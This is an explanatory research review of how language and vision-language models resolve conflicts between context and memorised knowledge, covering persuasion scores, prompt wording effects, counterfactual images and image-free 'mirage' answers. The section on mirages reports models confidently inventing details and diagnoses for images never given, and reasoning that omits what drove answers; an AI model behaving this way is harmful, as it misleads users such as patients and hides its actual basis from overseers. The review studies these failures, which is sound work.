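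But the two studies also tested different kinds of memory. Much of the memory that Longpre and colleagues measured was of answers from fine-tuning. In one of their experiments, the memorisation ratio (remembered answers as a share of remembered and passage answers) was 29.5% on questions the model had trained on and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in its training set. A model fine-tuned on poorly matched passages, which often lacked the answer, also ignored good passages more often later. Swapping the names in a passage does not by itself make a model answer from memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on another set for a model trained with many passages per question.

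The 96% also needs qualifying. Xie and colleagues' prompt told the models to answer from the evidence, so a model that chose Néma was partly following instructions. Some of the opposing passages were also true. ChatGPT's closed-book answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right, and when a remembered answer was wrong, the opposing passage gave the correct one. The 96% therefore includes useful corrections as well as mistakes. It does show that models usually accept a fluent passage when told to answer from the evidence, and many retrieval systems give their models the same instruction.

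### When the context has evidence for both sides

A search usually returns several pages, and some may support what the model remembers. Xie and colleagues varied the proportion of supporting pages. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA.

| Passages in the context | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against memory | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
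| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

A single supporting passage brought GPT-4 back to its remembered answer half the time, even when two passages opposed it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which slightly favoured the opposing passage when there was one on each side. The bias isn't obviously a fault, because a model whose memory is right more often than not should favour the remembered answer when the passages are evenly split.

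Other behavior is harder to justify. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when that passage came second, though the order of two passages is no evidence of which is true. ChatGPT also needed more detail to choose an answer that contradicted its memory than one that matched it. When Xie and colleagues cut the opposing passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

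### Committing to an answer first

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, from May 2026, tests newer models and argues that earlier studies disagree because they put models in different situations. It uses 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence false claim such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". In the simplest condition, the model reads the claim and then the question. In another, the prompt first tells the model what it answered earlier. In a third, the model's closed-book answer appears as its earlier turn, and the user then presents the claim. In a separate experiment with 100 questions, the prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge and warns that the document may contain errors.

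The table gives the context-following rate in each condition.

| Model | Claim alone | Told of its earlier answer | Own answer in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
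| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The claims in the first column complicate the explanation from coherence, because they came with no supporting detail and four of the five models still accepted nearly all of them. Models seem to resist a name-swapped passage because of the contrary evidence left in it, such as the monument, and a bare sentence contains no such evidence. Supporting detail may matter mainly when something else in the context contradicts the claim, as it did for ChatGPT's shortened passages.

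*Three Regimes* attributes the fall in the third condition to memory, which it says competes with the claim once the model has given an earlier answer. There are two other possible causes. The earlier answer is now part of the context, so the model may be weighing two statements in the context against each other. Also, only this condition's prompt introduced the claim with the words "New source disagrees", which would make a careful reader doubt it. Memory probably still plays some part, since the models kept to their answers about famous subjects more than to those about obscure ones.

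About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in the third condition matched neither the claim nor its memory, so much of its fall did not come from returning to the remembered answer.

*ClashEval* defined context bias using only questions the model answers correctly without the context, so these rates also don't measure that bias. Without the claim, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false claims replaced answers that were already wrong. When Llama was told its earlier answer, it accepted the claim 56.6% of the time if that answer was right and 83.0% of the time if it was wrong. The other four models showed no clear difference.

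The study also tested a narrow range of cases. Every false context was a single sentence, and every question came from one dataset that heavily over-represents directors, authors and screenwriters.

### Famous subjects and obscure ones

Yu and colleagues had already linked how often a model keeps to memory with how often the subject appeared in its training data. They counted how often each country and city in their false-capital test appeared in the 210 million documents used to train Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its true capital. The result also depended on the false city. The models were more likely to repeat the false answer when it was Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than when it was Beijing.

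That second result conflicts with Longpre and colleagues' finding that, on questions close to the training data, models adopted popular replacement names more readily than obscure ones. Both results could hold for their own tests. Beijing's strong association with China counts against it as the capital of Poland, while a famous person's name may be easier to recognise as an answer. Neither study tested this explanation, so the effect of the false answer's popularity remains unclear.

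Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment in September 2026 on 31 models from four families, and added five other kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and the founders of companies. Larger models kept the remembered answer more often, partly because they had learned more facts. The rank correlation between size and the share of remembered answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that a larger model always kept a larger share. The pattern has exceptions; among the Pythia models, for example, the larger ones kept fewer remembered answers about company headquarters.

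The effect of a country's frequency was less consistent across models. It was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in others, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest tested. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models trained on so much text that they know even obscure countries well, or that the study's measure, how often a country's name appears in general text, doesn't match how often it appears in the models' training data.

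The replication and *Three Regimes* disagree about the effect of a subject's popularity. In *Three Regimes*, popularity made almost no difference to four of the five models when they saw the claim alone. It mattered once their own answer was in an earlier turn. Claude then accepted 95.3% of claims about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71.7% of claims about the most-viewed. *Three Regimes* concludes that how well a model knows a fact matters mainly when the model has been prompted to draw on its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues' 17 models showed the popularity effect without any earlier answer.

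A simpler explanation for both results may be that popularity can't show much effect in a model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Suppose fame divides a model's odds of following a claim by four. A model that follows 99% of claims about obscure subjects (odds of 99 to 1) would still follow 96% of claims about famous ones, but a model that follows 70% would drop to 37%. GPT-5.5, shown the claim alone, resisted one of 150 claims about the least-viewed subjects and two of 150 about the most-viewed, far too few to reveal a trend.

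The same applies to the two Qwen models. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0% of the time and Qwen3-32B 2.1%, so there was almost no variation for the country's frequency to explain. In *Three Regimes*, Llama was the only model that often did not follow a claim when it appeared alone, and the only one that showed a popularity effect in that setting. It followed 94.7% of claims about the least-viewed subjects and 72.0% about the most-viewed. Some of the claims it did not follow were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul, but in most cases Llama had learned the correct answer.

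### Measuring persuasion and susceptibility

Counting a model's answers misses any effect of the context that is too small to change the answer. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) instead measure changes in the model's probabilities. They give each context a persuasion score and each question about a particular subject a susceptibility score.

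For a context c, a question q and possible answers a, the persuasion score is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer given that context, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts under consideration, weighted by how likely each is. The score is zero when the context leaves the probabilities at their average and grows as it moves them further away. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over the contexts:

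χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q)

Suppose the question about Poland has two equally likely contexts. One names London, and the model gives London 80% and Warsaw 20%. The other names Warsaw, and the model gives Warsaw 100%. The averages are 40% for London and 60% for Warsaw. With natural logarithms, the first context scores 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) = 0.33, and the second scores log(1/0.6) = 0.51. The question's susceptibility is the average of these scores, 0.42. It would be 0 if neither context affected the model's probabilities, and 0.69 if the model always gave 100% to the city named in the context.

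The true statement gets the higher persuasion score in this example, so a high score does not mean that the model was misled. The score also does not show whether the model moved towards the context's answer. In tests on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the contexts whose answer the model gave had significantly higher scores for 59% of topics on open questions, but for only 34% on yes-or-no questions.

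Du and colleagues compared real subjects with invented ones across 122 topics. Answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context in 73 topics with open questions and 61 with yes-no questions, which supports the link between familiarity and resistance. But the correlation between susceptibility and how often a subject and its answer appeared together in the training data was only −0.23. Susceptibility varied widely among obscure subjects and was seldom high among very familiar ones.

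### Facts that change

*DYNAMICQA* (2024) sorts questions into static facts, facts that change over time and facts in dispute, and applies a version of the persuasion score to passages with altered answers. The passages shifted models' answers most easily on static facts. Facts that change might have been expected to shift more easily, since the training data contains several versions of them. The number of times editors had changed a fact on Wikipedia predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did. This pattern would make retrieval work worst on the facts that most need updating.

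Another test, MULAN, had led its developers to the opposite conclusion. In *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) ran each study's method on the other's questions to investigate the disagreement. The table gives the persuasion measure from *DYNAMICQA* on both sets of questions. A higher score means the context shifted the model's answers more.

| Model | DYNAMICQA: static | DYNAMICQA: changing | MULAN: static | MULAN: changing |
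|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.86 | 6.61 | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| Mistral Instruct | 5.84 | 5.66 | 4.31 | 5.94 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 3.94 | 3.38 | 4.39 | 4.90 |

The measure is the same but the results are opposite, so the difference comes from the questions. *DYNAMICQA* uses the same types of question for changing and unchanging facts and separates the two by edit count. Many of the facts it classes as changing stay the same. A film's director, for example, does not change however often editors revise the page, and Dey and colleagues note that such revisions often just clarify which film is meant. *MULAN* starts from relations whose answers do vary over time. Its finding that changing facts are easier to update held under both methods and deserves more weight.

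*Three Regimes* also tested edit counts and found that they predicted nothing once it controlled for popularity. But it counted all edits to a subject's Wikidata page, and that total is a poor guide to whether a particular fact has changed.

### How the claim and the question are worded

The largest effects in this literature come from changes in wording. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence about a capital and changed only the text that followed it. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt ended with a plain question and space for an answer, but it did so 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country changed each time. In every modern model family they tested, the wording changed at least one model's rate by more than 80 percentage points.

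"Of course" may read as the start of a correction, in which case the model's continuation is sensible. Fouilhé and colleagues also fed every model raw text, without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, so chat products may be steadier. Still, a single phrasing apparently can't establish how strongly a model favors its memory over the text it is given.

Text between the claim and the question also affects how often models follow the context, though less predictably. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false capital increased context-following in all 31 models, typically by 19 points. But in one Pythia model, an unrelated paragraph about plant cells raised it from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph sometimes lowered it, by as much as 39 points. So some of the supporting passage's effect may come from its length, at least in Pythia.

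The phrasing of a false claim also affects how well it persuades a model. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 styles each and analysed 16 open models. They kept only facts already in a model's memory, and counted the model as persuaded only if it both affirmed the false answer and denied the true one. Averaged over the models, the most persuasive styles included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with small children. The least persuasive included hedged claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief.

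Much of this behavior is reasonable. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that still answers Paris is interpreting the sentence correctly. Answering London after "Suppose London is the capital of France" is also weak evidence of gullibility, because the user is asking the model to assume it. The tests used templates and models with at most about 30 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the strongest current systems.

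An instruction about which source to use can outweigh all of this. In *Three Regimes*, asking models for their own knowledge cut the rate at which they followed the context to between 6% and 71%, while the rate was 100% when they were told to use only the document. GPT-5.2 did much worse on the similar memory-only task in the previous section, where plausible passages often drew it away from its own answer. Those passages contained more than one bare sentence, and the instruction in *Three Regimes* also warned of errors, so the 6% rate for GPT-5.5 is probably close to a best case.

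### Documents from real searches

DRUID, the dataset behind Augenstein's finding that conflicts with memory are rare, contains real evidence for checking claims, none of it written to contradict a model. Results on DRUID suggest that other features of a page matter more in practice than whether it conflicts with memory. Models made most use of pages from fact-checking organisations, probably because these address the claim directly and assertively. They also made more use of pages that resembled the question and pages published after the claim, and were less faithful to long pages.

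References to outside sources in the DRUID documents made little difference, although an appeal to authority was one of the most persuasive styles in the template study. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a citation in a long article is much less prominent than one in a single-sentence claim. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that results from templates hold for real pages. No single feature of the DRUID documents reliably predicted whether a model would fail to use them.

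The task also affected whether models relied on the context or on memory. In follow-up work by Augenstein's group, conflicts tended to make models rely more on the context when checking claims. On common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer, the models relied more on memory.

### Separating the causes

On this evidence, the main problem with current text models is that they accept claims in their context too readily, at least when the context contains one plausible claim and nothing that contradicts it. *ClashEval* supports this conclusion. Across different models and methods, resistance to a claim increases when other evidence in the context contradicts it or when the model has good knowledge of the subject. The effect of knowledge is visible only when the model doesn't already accept nearly every claim. The apparent resistance to claims about changeable facts came from one dataset's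 labels, and the effects of unrelated text and of the false answer's popularity vary from test to test.

It is still unclear whether an earlier answer helps a model resist conflicting text by engaging its memory or just by adding a competing statement to the conversation. An experimenter could test this by inserting into the model's earlier turn an answer it would never have given. If the model kept to the inserted answer as firmly as to its own, the effect would come from consistency with the earlier turn rather than from memory.

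Counting answers is too coarse to settle the dispute over popularity. With an open model, the experimenter can measure the odds of the claim against the remembered answer, even when the model accepts the claim 99% of the time. If popularity lowers those odds by the same factor with and without an earlier answer, the situations that *Three Regimes* separates are one process at different points on a scale. They are distinct if popularity lowers the odds only after an earlier answer.

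The same experiment could test coherence by presenting each false claim in four ways: as a bare sentence, as a fluent passage, as the same passage with one clue to the true answer left in, and as a bare sentence followed by unrelated text of equal length. With three conversation histories (no earlier answer, the model's own answer, and a planted answer), five wordings of the question, and a true and a false version of each claim, each question needs 120 prompts, or 270,000 calls for 450 questions and five models. The 9,970 calls in *Three Regimes* cost about $110. At that rate, the whole experiment would cost roughly $3,000, and somewhat more because the passages are longer.

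## When a picture contradicts what is usually true

Text models tend to accept a plausible false sentence even when it contradicts what they learned in training. Vision-language models (VLMs) often make the opposite mistake with pictures, called prior bias, and answer based on what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. For example, many VLMs answer that a chicken has two legs when the picture shows three.

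These models may fail to detect the third leg, or they may detect it and still answer from their priors. A more accurate image encoder would help with the first failure but do little for the second, so fixing the problem requires knowing which one is happening.

### Before counterfactual images

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) found that a system could often answer a popular set of questions about pictures without using the pictures. For example, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". The researchers paired questions with a second, similar picture for which the answer was different, so a system that relied on the question alone would get at least one of the two wrong.

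*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) counted how often captioning systems named objects that weren't in the picture. A system that has learned that kitchens contain sinks may well mention a sink when the photograph doesn't show one.

Ordinary pictures can't take the question much further, because they seldom contradict a strong expectation. Counterfactual images do so by design.

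### One leg too many

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built 464 test images in seven domains and showed each at three sizes. They first tested five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their knowledge of the subjects, and all five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on the test images.

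| Domain | Alteration | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Logos | Changed emblems, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.87% |
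| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |

Mean accuracy is 17.05%, and 75.7% of all answers matched the canonical one. The illusions raise the mean because their questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The other six domains average 11.4%. The grids don't test memory of the world, since Vo and colleagues invented them. A model that misses the odd cell in a grid is following the pattern around it.

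The models also answered a simpler yes-or-no question, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were correct for every original picture but for only 25.11% of the altered versions. Random guessing would score about 50%, so it can't explain these results.

Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of canonical answers fell by 40.58 points. They conclude that the background prompts a model to recognise the subject and recall the usual answer. But accuracy rose only about half as much as the share of canonical answers fell, so many of the answers that no longer followed the prior were still wrong. Removing the background may also make the parts easier to pick out, which would help a model with weak visual perception.

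Poor vision probably explains some of these failures, because parts of the test are hard for people too. With limited time, human scores ranged from about 45% to 96%. The best evidence against poor vision comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors. Using only the vision encoders' output, the probe determined the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The internals of the five commercial models aren't public, so this result must come from other models. It shows that the encoders preserve the information, but the language model may still be unable to extract it.

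### Small counts that people get right

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a counting test that people find easy. It has 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects, from giraffes to the Starbucks logo. For each pair, an image generator produced an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one part, such as giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. People checked every pair and rejected any in which the altered part wasn't clearly visible. Most of the counts are small because models miscount large numbers of objects even when they have no expectation about how many there should be.

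The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026. Each question offered four answers, among them the true count and the usual one. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on counterfactual ones, while people's fell from 98.9% to 97.5%.

The human figures come from a majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. The volunteers had also passed a ten-picture trial in which six pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures. Neither advantage comes close to explaining the 48-point gap.

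Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6%. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the strongest current models may do better.

On counterfactual images, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the canonical count. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. When the models had to give a number without seeing options, the share was still about 74%.

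A canonical answer shows that the prior determined the answer, but not whether it overrode clear evidence or filled in for evidence the model never had. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that models with poor counting ability would have spread their errors over different numbers. That doesn't quite follow, because the usual answer is also the best guess when the view is bad, as when someone glimpses a chicken through fog and says that it has two legs.

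Some results suggest that models have trouble seeing what is in the pictures. On altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when the true count was two and only 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such decline, presumably because a model can report a spider's eight legs without counting them. Models also gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. This difference fits trouble with seeing, since an extra tail is easier to notice than a missing leg, and it should be smaller if memory simply overrode the picture.

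### Five attempts to make the models look

Alzahrani and colleagues tried five changes to find out what caused the errors. The table gives the effect of each on counterfactual images, in percentage points.

| Change | What they did | Accuracy | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Wrote "animal" in the question instead of "parrot" | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blurring | Blurred everything except the parts to be counted | +4.3 | −4.8 |
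| Warning | Told the model that some images were altered and to count only what it saw | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Thinking | Let four open models reason before answering | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Attention | Gave the counted parts more weight inside 14 open models | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The first result means the model doesn't need the word "parrot" to call up the prior, because recognising the bird in the picture is enough. Blurring should make the bird harder to recognise, so the gain fits this explanation. But the blur also shows the model where to look, because only the parts it has to count stay sharp.

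The warning gives the models roughly the hint that the human volunteers had from their trial. It raised average accuracy to just 53.8%.

The attention test needs some explanation. At each layer, a language model has a number of attention heads, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The tokens that represent the picture are among them. A head computes a score z for every token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

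weight of token j = exp(z_j) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, the tokens covering the counted parts received 35.2% more attention than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6%. These are correlations, and clearer pictures might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

So the researchers added log α to the scores of the tokens covering the counted parts, which multiplies exp(z) for those tokens by α before the weights are rescaled. If the parts had 10% of a head's attention, α = 3 would raise their share to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. The researchers changed only the 5% to 10% of heads that best tracked the right region, and in some versions they also blocked the rest of the picture.

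The intervention adds nothing to what the encoder supplied, so lost evidence in the encoder can't explain the errors that the intervention corrected. But the average gain was only 3.3 points, even though people had marked the right region in advance and the researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model. Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate model, gained 0.9 points.

Each of the four changes that worked recovered about a tenth of the 42-point drop, which shows that models underuse some of the evidence they have. The other nine-tenths may have a different cause.

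### Examples, upside-down animals and reversed rules

Larger gains come from showing the model what the task is. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put worked examples before each question, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". They reasoned that a few examples can't teach a model to count legs, so if the examples correct its errors, it must already have been able to count them.

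The tests covered leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, and objects' orientations and relative positions. With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved by 27.2 points on counterfactual images but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, the model should have improved by similar amounts on both.

The examples mixed ordinary and altered pictures, and each possible answer appeared about equally often. A model could still have learned from them to avoid the usual answer and make the next most obvious guess, such as three for a bird. Something like that may have happened in the counting task, where accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered pictures and fell by 6.3 on ordinary ones. It can't explain the results on the other four tasks, where accuracy rose by between 12.3 and 39.8 points on altered pictures and also rose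 slightly on ordinary ones.

Vo and colleagues had reported the opposite, that examples of five-legged pumas didn't help and that some models' responses questioned them. The results may differ because Vo and colleagues tested commercial models, while Wang and colleagues tested open ones, of which the smaller gained much less than the large. The number and mix of examples may matter too. Running both sets of examples on the same models would show whether the examples contribute to the difference.

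Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, made Vo and colleagues' counting images less familiar by turning them upside down. The new question didn't mention an animal and asked for the number of "ITEMs", with one ITEM defined as one visible leg. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.7% overall and from 3.6% to 22.2% on the animal images. An upside-down picture contains no more information than an upright one, so the most likely explanation is that it triggers the prior less strongly.

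The new wording alone raised accuracy to 15.0%, whereas renaming the subject had no effect in CounterCount. Alam's version went further by replacing the name of the thing to be counted and asking for "visible" legs. The word "visible" works as a mild version of the warning.

Alam also showed models a finished board from a game such as noughts and crosses and asked them to name the winner or loser. Under the normal rules they were right 67.1% of the time. When the prompt reversed the rules, so that three in a row loses, they were right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing between two players. Replacing "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words "KAP" and "POM" raised the score under reversed rules to 63.1%, and explaining that KAP was the favourable outcome lowered it to 53.5%. Misreading the boards can't explain these changes, because the boards were identical. The scores under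 reversed rules also dropped when the board was typed out as text, so this prior comes from the language model and has little to do with vision.

A change of wording can also change a model's answer about an ordinary photograph. In one case from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a woman holds a mushroom up to a girl, and the model has to complete a description of the scene. Rewording the text without changing its meaning lowered the prior probability of "nose" from 99.8% to 14.8%, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to the correct "face". The paper presents ten such cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

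These experiments make it likely that large models often detect the evidence but still answer from memory, at least when the picture shows a familiar thing with a few clearly visible parts. Perception errors probably matter more for small models and for crowded pictures, such as a Go board with an extra row. In Visual CounterFact, a test of altered colours and sizes, models often answer from the image instead.

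### Enlarging the evidence

If a model misses a detail because the detail is small, a close-up should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with PriVE-Bench, which pairs ordinary and counterfactual images, including objects, fashion logos and brain scans. The prompts remind the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture, which makes the test harsher than ordinary use. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly for the original images and 46.7% for the altered ones.

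The researchers then gave the models crops or enlarged panels of the altered region. For each model, the table shows the change in accuracy from whichever worked better.

| Model | Better view | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zoom | +11.8 |
| GPT-5 | Crop | +4.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Zoom | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Zoom | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Zoom | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Crop | −2.2 |
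| Gemma-3-12B | Zoom | −5.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Crop | −5.7 |

The close-ups helped both commercial models but almost none of the open ones, for which the size of the detail evidently wasn't the main obstacle. For counting, even the best view lowered average accuracy across all the models by 3.1 points. This may be because counting legs requires knowing which legs belong to the animal, and a crop can remove the rest of its body.

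Showing the original and altered pictures together helped more of the models. Seven of the eight improved, with GPT-5 gaining 7.8 points, though Gemma-3-12B lost 8.0. But an ordinary user seldom has an unaltered copy to compare.

Sun and colleagues prepared the close-ups in advance, so their results don't show whether a model would zoom in without being prompted to. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and enlarging images, and it used them on only 29.66% of the questions.

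### Details that have no name

A model can also fail to use what a picture shows even when no familiar answer conflicts with it. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models two pictures of the same kind of object, with a point marked on the first, and asked which of four points on the second matched it. Some points had everyday names, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others had none, such as the place where two frame tubes meet.

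The researchers compared the models' answers with what their internal vectors contained. They checked whether the marked point's vector was most similar to that of the true match among the four candidates. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B; guessing would score 25%. The last two rows come from a version that used drawn shapes instead of photographs.

| What the model had to match | Answered at once | Answered after reasoning | Comparison of internal vectors |
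|---|---|---|---|
| Points with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes, such as stars | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

Reasoning nearly closed the gap between the information inside the model and its answers for named points, but it made the answers for squiggles worse, apparently because the model wrote inaccurate descriptions of the shapes and then relied on them. Comparing vectors is easier than the model's task, since the researchers' software specifies which parts of the images to compare. However, that advantage also applies to stars, which gave the model no trouble.

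Shahgir and colleagues then taught a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, a name for each squiggle. The training did not include comparing shapes across two pictures. The model's accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor", and to 62.8% when they were random strings of letters and digits. With a name for each shape, the model could solve the task by matching names.

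The same model could learn to match shapes without names. After training on the matching task itself, it scored 98.7% on new squiggles and 99.4% on moderately sized mazes, a kind of shape it had never trained on. It had apparently learned to compare the shapes directly.

This complicates the usual interpretation of the counterfactual tests. A squiggle has no usual answer, yet the models left much of the evidence about it unused. So when a model fails to count a chicken's third leg, the prior for "two" may be only part of the reason. The language model may also be poor at using any visual detail it can't easily put into words. Weakening the prior, as visual contrastive decoding tries to do, would not fix the second problem.

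### Pictures that were never there

Unlike the earlier experiments, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about pictures that weren't there. It posed 200 questions about images without attaching any, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt. When the prompts included instructions of the kind testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

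The researchers call these descriptions mirages, and some included car number plates and expiry dates. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from medical images that didn't exist, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could get an alarming diagnosis.

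Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them.

That ratio overstates the case because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% without them, a ratio of 63%. Guessing would score 25%. Above that level, the model kept 22.9 of 51 points without the images, or 45%, which is still a lot for a test that is supposed to require them.

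Part of the explanation is that the answers can be predicted from the questions alone. The researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray test, without the images. It beat both the leading VLMs and the average radiologist on questions held back from training.

A model should respond differently when a picture is missing than when it contradicts what the model learned in training. If a picture shows a three-legged chicken, the context supports "three", the model's memory supports "two", and the model should answer "three". With no picture, the context supports no answer, so there is no knowledge conflict, and the model should report that the picture is missing. A model that scores high without images may be good at guessing and still use images carefully when it has them. A model could also pass every counterfactual test and still describe an X-ray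 that failed to upload.

Asadi and colleagues' cleaning procedure discards every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. All three models' image-free answers to the remaining questions were wrong, so a model can be right only if the picture changes its answer. GPT-5.1 still scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions. On MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, its score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The model may have kept to its wrong expectations there, or it may be bad at interpreting microscope images.

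A model's written reasoning won't reveal whether it used the picture. Asadi and colleagues found that explanations of images the model was never given look just like explanations of real ones. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) edited objects out of pictures and found that the reasoning of eight open models could fail to mention an object even when removing it greatly changed the prediction.

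In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the question. In the other, it forms something like an image internally and describes that. If they are right, rewriting test questions to remove the clues would address only the first kind. They label an answer a mirage if the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the picture, but this can mislabel cases where the model used the picture and it confirmed what the model expected.

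The same difficulty affects a safeguard that Asadi and colleagues recommend: asking each question with and without the picture and comparing the replies. This works well for detecting a failed upload, because the replies should be alike if the model had no picture either time. It is less useful for detecting an override, because a model that correctly says "two" both times when asked how many legs an ordinary chicken has may give the same replies for a chicken pictured with three.

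## What happens inside the model when the two compete

A model's answers show whether it used its memory or the context, but not how that was determined. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also read and change the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. If an identifiable part of the network determines whether the model uses memory or context, an operator could set that part directly.

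### Heads, feed-forward layers and the logit lens

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 32 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. It keeps a running vector for every token, and each layer adds two things to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The layer's attention heads produce the attention output by moving information between tokens. One head might copy a name from the start of the prompt to the position where the answer will appear. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time, so it can't copy anything from elsewhere in the prompt. Many researchers regard it as the main store of facts because it can add what the weights associate with a token, such as "Apple" for "iPhone".

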